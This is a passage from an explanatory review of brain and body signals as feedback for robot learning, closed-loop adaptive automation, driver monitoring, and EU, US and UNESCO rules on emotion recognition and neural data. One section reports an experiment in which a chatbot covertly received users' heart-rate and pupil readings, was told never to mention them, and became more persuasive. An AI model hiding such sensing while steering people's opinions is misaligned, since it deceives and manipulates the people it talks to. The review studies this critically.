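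A robot can also use the response to correct a single mistake without learning anything. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues had a Baxter robot start reaching for one of two objects and switch to the other if the decoder detected an error response. They analysed live sessions with four people. When the decoder misclassified someone's response and the robot went to the wrong object, the person often produced a second response that was easier to detect, though the robot did not yet act on it.

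A decoder must be more accurate to correct a robot's individual choices than to help it learn. Suppose a robot picks the right object 70% of the time, as Baxter did in these sessions, and a decoder is right 70% of the time about both good and bad choices. The robot ends up at the right object if it chose well and the decoder detected no error ($0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$), or if it chose badly and the decoder detected the error ($0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$). The total is still 70%, so the decoder doesn't improve the robot's accuracy. A robot that was right 90% of the time would drop to 70%. A robot that learns can do better with the same decoder, because it can combine many responses before it changes its behaviour.

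### From a brain response to a reward

Many robot tasks give a reward only for success and a penalty for a collision. An agent that never succeeds by chance then has almost nothing to learn from. Brain responses can fill in feedback along the way, in four steps:

1. A person watches the robot make some deliberate mistakes, and a decoder learns to tell the responses to mistakes from the responses to correct moves.
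2. While the agent learns, the program cuts out a short stretch of EEG after each move.
3. The decoder turns that stretch into a probability $p_t$ that the person saw an error.
4. The program subtracts this probability, multiplied by a weight $w$, from the task reward, and the agent learns from the result:

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t - w\,p_t$$

Researchers call such an addition to the task reward "reward shaping". The decoder's probability estimates how likely it is that an error occurred, not how bad the error was. In one experiment that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues review, a decoder could tell large errors from small ones about 60% to 70% of the time, but two later attempts to do this failed. A slightly clumsy move and a dangerous one might therefore reduce the agent's reward by the same amount.

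To see how much a poor decoder can contribute, suppose it gives only yes-or-no answers, and flags 70% of bad actions and 30% of good ones. The average penalty is $0.7w$ for a bad action and $0.3w$ for a good one, a gap of $0.4w$. A single viewing is unreliable. Each flag has a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so after $n$ viewings of each action, the difference between their average penalties has a standard deviation of

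$$w\sqrt{\frac{0.21 + 0.21}{n}}.$$

After one viewing of each action, the standard deviation of the noise is $0.65w$, which is larger than the gap. After ten viewings of each, it is $0.20w$, about half the gap, and the chance that the good action has more flags than the bad one is less than 2%.

Raising the weight makes the feedback count for more against the task reward but does not make it more reliable, because the weight multiplies the gap and the noise equally. Robots with many joints rarely repeat a move exactly, so the learning algorithm has to treat similar moves as repeated viewings of the same move.

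### Errors that do not average out

More viewings help only if the decoder's mistakes are random. The brain's response to errors is partly a reaction to the unexpected. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* describes it as a response to unusual actions, and parts of it resemble the P300, a brain response to rare events. During calibration, the robot usually errs in only about 20% to 30% of its moves, so a decoder could learn to detect rarity as well as error.

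Suppose the agent discovers a good shortcut that the person has never seen, and the decoder flags it 80% of the time. Its average penalty is $0.8w$, compared with $0.7w$ for a familiar bad move. After about 150 viewings of each, this gap too would be two standard deviations wide, but in the wrong direction. The person would probably have got used to the shortcut by then, but the agent may drop it after a few penalties, before that can happen.

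Some evidence suggests that the brain's response to errors is not only surprise. In the experiments by Iturrate and colleagues, the devices moved at random at the start of each run, so mistakes were common at first and became rarer as the devices learned. The decoder's accuracy stayed about the same throughout. If it had been detecting only rare events, it should have done badly at the start. However, each move was a single step towards or away from a target, so a good move was unlikely to look strange.

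### The 2025 robot studies

Two studies from Korea University tried the method on harder tasks, but both replayed earlier brain recordings of 12 people rather than recording anyone while the agent learned. The recordings come from *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018). In that experiment, a square appeared on a screen, the participant pressed the matching arrow key, and a small humanoid robot, rather than a robot arm, turned its head towards the square or away from it.

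In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (July 2025), Kim, Shin and Lee trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting four obstacles. They trained the decoder for each person's brain responses on data from the other 11 people, so nobody needed calibration. The decoders were mostly 70% to 90% accurate, but the baseline may have been about 65%. About 35% of the original trials were errors, so a decoder that never reported an error would have been right that often unless the researchers balanced the two kinds of trial.

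In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain-based reward. It never succeeded with only the task reward, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts with a detailed, hand-designed reward. Kim and colleagues call the brain-based result comparable to the hand-designed one, though it is 15 percentage points lower. They also tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the arm learned best with 0.7.

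*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, November 2025) used a similar task with a simulated seven-jointed arm. It gives no figures for decoder accuracy. The study added $w(0.5 - p_t)$ to the reward, so the decoder had no effect when it rated an error and no error equally likely.

| Weight $w$ | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
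| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

At a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes. The researchers think it had become too cautious, because noisy penalties discouraged it from moving towards the goal. In the July study, 0.7 was the best weight, but the two results are hard to compare because a weight's effect depends on the size of the task reward, and the tasks and the length of training also differed. A developer would have to find a suitable weight for each new task. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points both with and without the brain signals, compared with a gain of 15 points at the best weight.

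A more basic problem is that the people recorded were watching a robot's head turn, so their responses were not reactions to the simulated arm's movements. For their responses to be informative, the program must have replayed responses to errors after the arm's bad moves and responses to correct actions after its good ones. That would require a rule that could already tell which moves were bad. Neither paper explains how its program matched responses to moves. The November paper mentions only that the program streamed the recordings "sequentially". If that means in their original order, the feedback was unrelated to the arm's movements and the gain needs another explanation.

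At best, then, these studies test whether an agent can learn despite a real decoder's mistakes, not whether people watching the arm would have produced useful responses. Ehrlich and Cheng's results give reason to doubt that they would. Their participants also did the task with a cursor in place of the robot, and the decoders were 90.6% accurate for the cursor but only 69.0% for the robot. Decoders trained on one version did significantly worse on the other, and the researchers advise against reusing them without recalibration. The agreement decoder described in the previous section, which failed in conversation, had a similar problem.

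Live feedback would also take a long time. In the July study, the arm trained for 150,000 steps, and the EEG was split into two-second stretches. If a person had to watch every step, and each step needed its own stretch of EEG, training would take about 83 hours.

One way to shorten this is to learn a model of the person's reactions. In a 2020 experiment described by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, Akinola and colleagues trained a network on live responses to predict which moves a person would approve of. The network guided a simulated robot's early exploration, and the robot then learned from the task reward alone. It performed about as well as a robot trained with a detailed hand-designed reward. But the researchers reported results only for the five of seven participants whose decoders were accurate enough.

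### Compared with pressing a button

A person who can watch a robot can usually also press a button when it goes wrong. Suppose they press it for 95% of bad actions and 5% of good ones. The gap in average penalty is then $0.9w$, which is 2.9 times the standard deviation of the noise after a single viewing of each action. The 70% decoder would need about 22 viewings of each action to reach the same ratio, so brain responses have to be much more plentiful than button presses to be as useful.

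In *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023) compared feedback from live EEG with feedback from key presses. A simulated arm had to carry a block around a wall, while three people gave feedback through EEG and three pressed "y" or "n". Vukelić and colleagues report comparable performance, but with only three people in each group, they could have missed even a large difference. The task was also easy to judge, because a green arrow showed the correct direction before each move. People only had to notice whether the arm followed the arrow, and the program that drew it could have generated the same feedback automatically.

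In a larger experiment, Luo and colleagues tested 12 people on four simulated movement tasks, using a decoder that detected errors with 70% accuracy. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, agents trained on the brain signals earned less reward than those trained on people's explicit answers, for every person and every task. Luo and colleagues said that collecting more trials improved the results.

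Giving feedback through brain signals still takes effort, although the usual argument for them is that they require none. Giving explicit feedback on every move is tiring, and *Evaluating robotic actions* points out that asking surgeons to label a robot's actions adds to an already heavy workload. But with brain signals, people still have to watch closely, because a mistake they miss produces no response. When Iturrate and colleagues had nine other people rate the workload of their three tasks with the NASA-TLX, the averages were 28 out of 100 for the cursor and 42 and 47 for the arms. Participants also had to limit their blinking and eye movements to rest periods and go through calibration, which took 25 minutes on average, while pressing a button to give feedback requires neither.

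Dry caps could reduce the burden because they are quicker to put on than caps with gel under the electrodes. Vukelić and colleagues compared the two by measuring the chance that a decoder would score a response to an error higher than a response to a correct move. This was 91% with gel and 84% with the dry cap, although different people wore each. The tests took place under laboratory conditions, as did all 13 studies covered by *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a review of nine years of research.

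Brain responses make the most sense as feedback for people who can't easily press a button because their hands are busy or they are paralysed. Roset and colleagues tested a system that learned to open and close a hand from a person's brain signals, using the brain's responses to errors as feedback. Over four sessions, its accuracy in choosing movements rose from chance towards the accuracy of its error decoder, which was 64% for a person with a spinal cord injury and 69% for an uninjured person. The study tested only these two people, so it is too early to say how well the system would work for other patients.

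## Acting on a person's measured state

An AI system can also use an estimate of a person's workload, attention or stress to decide when to change how it works with them. Such a system runs in a closed loop, in which it senses a signal, estimates the person's state, decides whether to respond, acts, and then senses again. Engineers call this adaptive automation when the response moves work between the person and the machine.

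| Response | Example | Cost if the estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a task | The autopilot steers while the pilot deals with an alarm | A pilot who was coping loses control of the steering |
| Hand a task back | A pilot whose attention is drifting has to steer again | A busy pilot gets more work |
| Delay a message | A phone holds a notification until the driver has passed a junction | The message arrives too late |
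| Simplify a reply | A chatbot writes three lines instead of a page | The reply leaves out something the person needed |
| Offer help | A form offers to explain a question | The offer interrupts someone who was about to answer |

In an interview with the magazine Avionics (2005), Lieutenant Commander Dylan Schmorrow described a military system that let only high-priority messages through while a soldier was busy with a task that needed attention, holding back low- and medium-priority ones. A vehicle could also speak a warning such as "low on fuel" instead of displaying it if the visual parts of the driver's brain seemed overloaded.

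### Thresholds, baselines and switching back and forth

The simplest rule is to respond when the estimate passes a threshold. A single threshold for everyone works badly, because people's normal readings differ. Many systems therefore compare each reading $x$ with the person's own average $\bar{x}$, in units of that person's usual variation $s$:

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

A heart rate of 85 gives $z = 2$ for someone who averages 65 with a standard deviation of 10, but $z = -1$ for someone who averages 90 with a standard deviation of 5. Personal settings can also improve results. In a US Air Force experiment with a simulated drone, a neural network detected high workload in real time and triggered help. Performance improved more when the researchers set the difficulty level for each operator than when they used one level for the whole group. Help triggered by the network also worked better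 than help given at random moments.

A loop with one threshold tends to switch back and forth when readings are close to that threshold. Suppose a system takes over an operator's radio messages whenever estimated workload is above 70 out of 100, and four readings in a row are 68, 72, 69 and 73. The system takes the messages, returns them and takes them again. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, such as taking over the messages above 70 and returning them only below 50.

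Two thresholds don't prevent repeated switching when the system's own help causes the change in workload. If taking over the messages lowers the operator's workload from 75 to 45, the system will hand them back, and the workload will return to 75. To avoid this, the system also needs information about the task, such as whether the radio traffic has decreased.

### The engagement index

NASA researchers used this switching to choose an EEG measure. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, wanted a measure of how engaged people were in a flight task that could switch between manual and automatic control. The candidate that worked best was

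$$E = \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \theta}$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\theta$ are the power of three brain rhythms. Beta is faster than the alpha and theta rhythms described earlier, at about 13 to 22 cycles per second, and tends to increase with arousal. If beta power is 6, alpha 8 and theta 7, the index is 0.4. If beta falls to 4 and the other two rise to 10 each, it is 0.2.

Pope and colleagues ran the loop with both negative and positive feedback. Under negative feedback, the task became automatic when engagement rose and manual when it fell, so each switch should have pushed engagement back. Under positive feedback, the task stayed manual when engagement rose and automatic when it fell, so engagement should have drifted to extremes. A good index should therefore switch the task often under negative feedback and leave it in one mode for long, irregular periods under positive feedback. This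 index fitted that pattern best.

Freeman (1995) notes in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* that the original study had only six participants, and repeated it with 36. Participants used a joystick to correct a drifting marker on a screen. The program updated the index every two seconds and switched modes according to whether it was rising or falling, so it did not need a fixed threshold for each person. Only $\beta/(\alpha+\theta)$ consistently produced more switches under negative feedback; two simpler ratios did not.

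Tracking error was 11.07 under negative feedback and 12.03 under positive feedback, a difference of 8%, though Freeman had performance data for only 18 people. The comparison also favoured negative feedback, because positive feedback gives people the task when they are engaged and takes it away when their attention drifts. The expected pattern of switching does not prove that the index measures engagement. Muscle activity overlaps with the beta rhythm, so an index that partly registered the effort of using a joystick could switch in the same way.

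### Sensing compared with a schedule or a button

A better test, called a yoked control, is to give a second person the same switches at the same times. Both people get the same amount of automation, but only the first person's brain signals determine when it comes.

Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, divided 36 people into three groups. The first group's EEG controlled a tracking task, the second group received copies of the first group's schedules, and the third received random schedules. The first group had lower tracking error and reported lower workload than the other two. This is direct evidence that timing based on a person's brain signals can help.

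Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, found no such advantage when people also had to manage fuel, watch for faults and remember gauge readings. In one experiment, the system used EEG to switch the tracking task between manual and automatic modes. In another, people pressed the space bar to automate the task for ten seconds, the average length of an automatic period in the EEG experiment. Each experiment had a yoked control group, and each analysis covered 36 people.

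| Who or what controlled the automation | Average workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The person's own EEG | 58.6 |
| A copy of another person's EEG schedule | 63.3 |
| The person, with a button | 73.5 |
| A copy of another person's button schedule | 60.5 |

Neither the difference between the two EEG rows nor any difference in performance between those groups was statistically significant. The one sign of a benefit was that, among people inclined to trust automation too readily, those with the EEG system remembered the gauges better than those with copied schedules.

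Workload was about 20% lower with EEG control than with the button, which Bailey and colleagues count as an advantage of sensing. But people whose automation followed schedules copied from the button group also reported much lower workload than those who pressed the button, even though they had the same amount of automation. The button group did worse than its control group at managing fuel, too. The extra burden probably came from having to decide when to press, and an ordinary timer would remove that decision without EEG.

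A system can also respond to performance. In one experiment, people supervised several uncrewed vehicles, and automation switched on when a person's accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold. They noticed more changes and had a lower workload than with automation that did not depend on their performance. But performance gives little warning when a person has little to do, and a drop in accuracy may come too late to prevent a serious mistake.

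### Cameras that watch drivers

Closed-loop adaptation is most widely used in cars. Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU have needed an advanced driver distraction warning, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The French government's information service, Service-Public (2026), describes a camera behind the steering wheel that checks for inattention, with a separate rule for speeds between 20 and 50 km/h.

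Internet Info Agency's *EU Mandates Driver Distraction Warning Systems in All New Cars from 2026* (2026) reports that infrared cameras follow the driver's eyes and head, and that the car gives visible and audible alerts if the driver looks away from the road for more than 3.5 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in that time.

This loop's task is much easier than estimating workload from EEG. It measures where the driver is looking, applies a fixed time limit and responds in a way the driver can learn to expect. The alert also leaves the driver in control, so a false alarm is annoying but doesn't turn the wheel unexpectedly. But a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else may never trigger the alert.

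The Commission describes the newly required systems as life-saving. It is too early to measure how much the rule for all new cars has reduced crashes. The effect of the distraction warning will be hard to isolate because emergency brakes that detect pedestrians became compulsory on the same day. A fair test would compare cars that differ only in the warning. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (2026) calls the camera the most contentious part of the rules, and the same equipment could be used to monitor drivers for other purposes.

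### Timing a language model's help

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) used skin conductance and mouse movements to decide when a language model should offer help with general-knowledge questions. Thirty-two people answered multiple-choice questions while wearing two electrodes on the fingers of one hand.

The system calculated two scores for each question. One was based on the change in skin conductance since the question appeared, and the other on how often the cursor changed vertical direction, how often it stopped and for how long. Both scores also accounted for whether the question was known to be hard. The scoring was adjusted to each person using an initial block of 20 questions, on which they rated their mental load.

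If the higher of the two scores passed a threshold, a pop-up offered help. People who accepted could highlight any part of the question, and a small language model, Llama-2-7B, explained it. The threshold started at 12 and changed after every question:

| What happened | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| No offer, correct answer | +1 |
| No offer, wrong answer | −4 |
| Offer accepted, correct answer | −1 |
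| Offer accepted, wrong answer | −2 |
| Offer refused, correct answer | +4 |
| Offer refused, wrong answer | +2 |

A lower threshold makes an offer of help more likely. Someone who kept making mistakes without help would soon get an offer, and someone who kept refusing would get fewer offers.

Each person then completed three blocks of 20 questions in random order. In one block, the threshold followed these rules. In another, it changed by random amounts. In the third, the rules were reversed, so a wrong answer without help raised the threshold by 4. All three blocks used the same sensors and the same initial scoring. After each question, people said whether they had needed help. A missed need is a question on which the person needed help but the system didn't offer it.

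| Threshold changes | Correct answers | Offers per 20 questions | Offers accepted | Missed needs | Missed needs expected if offers were unrelated to need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the rules | 62% | 14.0 | 9.8 | 21% | 30% |
| Random | 55% | 11.2 | 6.8 | 43% | 44% |
| Rules reversed | 51% | 11.5 | 6.0 | 44% | 43% |

Liu and colleagues report 62% accuracy, and the fairer comparisons are with 55%, which was reached with random threshold changes, and with 51%. Both differences are statistically significant. They emphasise the rise from 41%, but that figure comes from the initial block, which everyone completed without help, so the comparison mixes the effect of timing with the effects of help and practice. Even with random threshold changes, accuracy rose by 14 of those 21 percentage points.

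The study also reports a fall in missed needs from 50.9% to 22.9% when it pools all the questions, while the table averages the rate for each person. Part of this fall has a simple explanation. A system that offers help on 14 of 20 questions, with no idea who needs it, will miss 30% of needs on average, and one that offers help on 11 will miss 45%. The last column applies this calculation to each condition. In the random and reversed conditions, the system did no better than offers unrelated to need. With the proper rules, it missed 21% instead of 30%, so its timing was better than chance, but by much less than the headline figures suggest. (The differences in the number of offers were not statistically significant.)

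The two control conditions were also poor versions of the system. In the reversed condition, the system missed an average of 44% of people's needs, with a standard deviation of 50% between people. This is possible only if it missed nearly all of some people's needs and almost none of other people's. Under the reversed rules, a wrong answer without help raised the threshold, making help even less likely on the next question. This positive feedback, as in the NASA experiments, probably left help stuck on for some people and off for others.

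The experiment therefore does not establish that sensing works better than a timer or a help button, because it tested neither. It had no condition without sensors either. The successful rules used people's answers and their responses to earlier offers, which could have improved the timing even if the sensors contributed nothing. The scores also included the known difficulty of each question, though Liu and colleagues describe this as a minor factor. To measure what sensing contributes, they could keep the rules and replace each person's sensor readings with someone else's.

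The system might work better than a button people press for help. In earlier surveys cited by Liu and colleagues, often fewer than 10% of people used optional clarifications. In their own study, 22 participants preferred the system to offer help unasked, and only three wanted more control. But these findings also support offering help on a timer or on every hard question.

A survey also does not always benefit from more correct answers. One question asked how a turbocharger works, and explaining the word "turbocharger" gives away the answer. That would be fine in a lesson, but a survey meant to measure what people know would overestimate their knowledge. Applying the rules also requires knowing which answers are correct, so they would not work for questions about people's opinions. For those questions, Liu and colleagues suggest using other signs of trouble, such as skipped questions.

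### Language models that would adapt to attention

Other designs would change what a language model writes as well as when it offers help. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a chatbot that would use EEG and eye tracking to sort a user's attention into five states. The paper presents plans for the system and two studies, but no results.

| Estimated state | Planned response |
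|---|---|
| High attention | Long, technical answers with several steps of reasoning |
| Stable attention | A balance of depth and simplicity |
| Dropping attention | Shorter paragraphs, quick questions, some humour |
| Cognitive overload | Brief summaries, step-by-step instructions, suggestions to take a break |
| Distraction | One clear message at a time, with moving elements on the screen |

The system would use the engagement index from 1995, along with blinks, pupil size and eye movements. To train it, ten students would read a technical passage for high attention, do arithmetic for stable attention and copy out the same sentence repeatedly for dropping attention. A decoder could score well on this data by recognising the task instead of the state of attention, and then fail in a conversation, where people read and type in every state. Zhang plans to reduce the problem by asking people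 about their attention every 30 to 60 seconds and having experts check the labels.

Another difficulty is that the headset for the main study has only one channel. The plan relies on independent component analysis to remove blinks, and the standard method needs several channels.

In the main study, 20 students would use both the adaptive chatbot and an ordinary one. If they preferred the adaptive one, it might be because they liked shorter answers or a livelier screen. A third chatbot, like the yoked controls at NASA, would test whether the sensing mattered by making the same changes but copying their timing from another user.

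*Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, NeuroChat, a language-model tutor that estimates a learner's engagement from alpha, beta and theta power and adjusts the complexity of its material. The right adjustment is not obvious from engagement alone, because a student may lose interest when the lesson is too easy or when it has become impossible to follow. The tutor should make the material harder in the first case and simpler in the second. Asking the student about the paragraph they just read would distinguish the two cases better than adding another electrode.

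### When stepping in does harm

A short calculation gives how sure a system should be before it acts. Suppose a response brings a benefit $B$ if the person really is overloaded and a cost $C$ if they are not, and the probability of overload is $p$. Acting is worthwhile on average when $pB > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

Suppose offering help has a benefit of 4 if the person is overloaded and a harm of 1 if they are not. The system should then offer help whenever overload is at least 20% likely. If taking over the controls has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 40 in the same two cases, the system should wait until overload is more than 80% likely. Alarms from the detector in the earlier example were true 31% of the time, so the system should respond to one by offering help but not by taking over.

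Liu and colleagues argue that failing to offer help when people need it can do more harm than offering it when they don't, because one hard question can wear people down and make their later answers worse. Most of their participants did not find the offers disruptive. But even offers that are easy to ignore can change how people work. Some participants began to wait for help, and one described feeling frustrated when it did not come. In a lesson, helping people at the first sign of effort can also take away the struggle through which they learn.

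People wait for help partly because they can't predict when it will come. They learn to work with a machine by noticing what it does in each situation, but a machine that responds to their state may behave differently in situations that look the same to them. Sixteen of the 32 participants noticed that help didn't arrive when they expected it. When a task switches between manual and automatic control, a person can lose track of whether they or the machine is doing it. If a chatbot shortens its answers for tired users, a person who gets a short answer can't tell whether there was little to say or the chatbot left something out.

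Liu and colleagues suggest that a system briefly explain why it is stepping in, for example by mentioning that the person has paused on a question. They also propose letting people choose between automatic help, a discreet signal that help is available, and help only on request. An explanation lets the person correct a wrong estimate of their state, but reading it takes attention that an overloaded person may not have.

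Afergan (2014) took a more cautious approach in a simulator for planning drone routes. The system acted only when it was highly confident in its estimate, and changed only parts of the display that the operator had no reason to monitor. This reduces false alarms and surprises, but also limits how much the system can help. The same approach would be hard to use in a chatbot, because the system would be changing the text the person is reading.

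## Hidden sensing, consent and the law

The adaptive systems described so far were designed to help the people they measured. But heart rate and pupil size are just as useful to someone who wants to sell those people something, change their minds or decide which of them to fire.

People have a good deal of control over what they say to a machine. A driver who has been awake for twenty hours can keep quiet about it, tell the route planner but not an employer, or rephrase the remark if the planner misunderstands it. The driver has none of these choices when a system infers tiredness from drooping eyelids. Nobody can hold their pupils at a steady width through a conversation, and hardly anyone knows how wide their pupils are. People therefore can't easily withhold these implicit signals, and they may never find out that a system has drawn a wrong conclusion from them.

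People can refuse a sensor only if they know about it and can manage without the device it is in. Agreeing to a sensor does not mean agreeing to every use of its data. For example, a virtual reality headset can use eye cameras to sharpen the part of the picture the wearer is looking at, and the same cameras measure pupil size.

### An experiment in hidden persuasion

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such data could make a chatbot more persuasive. Their 24 participants wore a headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and eye cameras, so the equipment felt the same whether or not the chatbot received the readings. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with 20 statements about topics such as education and social media, and chose four on which they had a clear view. They then had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, in which GPT-4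 Turbo, a model from 2023, argued for the opposite view in replies of at most two sentences.

In two of the conversations, after each of the person's turns, the model received their average heart rate and pupil size at rest and how much each had varied during the turn. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it had neither the measurements nor these instructions. Participants had one conversation of each kind before the researchers told them that the chatbot could use their heart rate and pupil size, and one of each kind afterwards.

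| Measure | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Average persuasiveness rating before disclosure (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Opinion moved towards the chatbot, all conversations | 25 of 47 (53%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Opinion moved away from the chatbot, all conversations | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |
| Chatbot replies containing a question mark | 68% | 92% |

Hidden sensing raised the persuasiveness rating by 1.42 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 2.17. With sensing on, opinions moved an average of 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position. This average covers conversations before and after disclosure, and leaves out three in which the person began exactly neutral. The shift is noticeable for a few minutes of talk, but Wei and colleagues measured it straight afterwards, so it may not have lasted.

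After disclosure, the advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. Telling people about the sensing may have protected them, but the drop could also have come from their having already had two arguments with the same chatbot. Disclosure always came halfway through, because people cannot forget what they have been told. Ratings fell suddenly at that point instead of drifting down, which makes boredom a less likely explanation, though four conversations are too few to rule it out. Telling a random half of the participants at the start would have been a better test. The 1.42-point result does not have this problem, because the two conversations it compares both came before disclosure and their order varied between people.

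Disclosure may not have protected participants' opinions, even if it did lower the ratings. The study found no clear evidence that sensing moved opinions less after disclosure than before, although it was too small to rule out a difference. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

A more serious limit is that the study can't isolate the effect of the data, because the chatbot received the data and extra instructions together. A preliminary test gives some idea of how the two combine. The researchers gave a model 63 things people had said while their heart rate was raised, and four judges looked for signs that its replies had adapted to the speaker's emotions.

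| What the model received | Judgments that the reply had adapted |
|---|---|
| Data and instructions | 99.6% |
| Instructions only | 15.1% |
| Data only | 2.8% |
| Neither | 7.1% |

The model visibly adapted only when it had both the readings and the instructions. But the judges did not assess whether it had identified the right emotion, and it might have adapted just as readily to invented numbers. The instructions could also have made the chatbot more assertive, which would fit the drop in questions. A yoked control like NASA's could test this by keeping the instructions but giving the chatbot another person's readings. If the chatbot kept its persuasive advantage, the sensors would have contributed nothing, and anyone could get the same effect with a better prompt.

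For now, the experiment is good evidence that a hidden change to a chatbot, including access to body signals, can make it more persuasive, but weak evidence that the signals themselves gave the chatbot useful information.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* quotes the ban, Article 5(1)(f), which covers both selling and using such systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. A large amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that it left the existing bans in place.

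The Act's reasons are closely related to the problem of consent. Recital 44, which the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, cites the intrusiveness of these systems and the imbalance of power at work and in education. A worker who fears for their job may agree to a system they would otherwise refuse.

Whether this ban applies to a system depends partly on what counts as an emotion. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, an explanatory note to the Act published on ai-act-law.eu, includes happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction among its examples. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and mentions systems that detect tired pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. It does not mention workload or stress.

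The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding, but they show how it expects regulators to interpret the law. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines count typing style, posture and facial expressions as biometric data. They also extend the ban to inferring intentions, although Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. It is unclear which intentions this covers, because the examples in the recital are all emotions. A factory robot that uses a worker's gaze to predict which part they will pick up next infers an intention, but probably not the kind the ban was meant to cover.

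The Commission reads the safety exception narrowly. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that the exception does not cover general wellbeing, so an employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression, even with good intentions.

Outside work and education, the law allows much more. As Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out, the ban does not cover all emotion recognition, so a shop or a political campaign that used a headset like the one in the persuasion study would not break it. The Act does require organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, and separately bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause them significant harm. Proving significant harm from a half-point change of opinion would be difficult. The Act also classes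 legal uses of emotion recognition as high-risk, but the July amendment delayed the resulting duties by 16 months, to December 2027.

### Neural data in the United States and at UNESCO

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies whose use of neural data is unfair or deceptive. That power might cover a company that secretly used brain signals to improve a sales pitch.

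Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own rules in 2025. Such laws mainly give people rights over their data, such as the right to delete it or limit its use. Some offer little help at work. Colorado's law, for instance, does not protect people as employees.

California has passed a law specifically for workplaces, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance*. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional state or collect their neural data. It defines neural data as information from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from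 non-neural information. This definition clearly covers EEG but probably not heart rate or pupil size, although nerves influence both.

California's ban on inferring emotions applies to any type of signal, while the EU ban applies only to inferences from biometric data. An AI tool that checked employees' written messages for signs of anger could therefore violate the California ban. The penalty is up to $500 per violation. A company with one violation for each of 200 monitored employees would owe at most $100,000, which a large employer could easily afford.

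The law's safety clause is badly worded. It permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. HR Dive, a trade publication, takes this to mean that employers may use the tools for safety. Barnes & Thornburg read the exception more narrowly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) describes an earlier draft that clearly allowed safety tools only if they did none of the forbidden things. Legislators removed this condition. Its removal and the word "otherwise" both support the broader reading. But on that reading an employer could try to justify almost any brain monitoring as a safety measure, so a court may well prefer the narrower one.

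UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology on 12 November 2025. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that it is not legally binding, so its influence depends on whether governments turn it into law. But its scope is wide. A UNESCO brochure refers to both neural data and "other data that may be used to infer mental states", which would cover the heart-rate and pupil data in the persuasion study. Smedley (2025) reports that the recommendation warns against monitoring productivity or profiling employees in workplaces, and stresses explicit consent and transparency.

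### A tired miner and a frustrated call-centre worker

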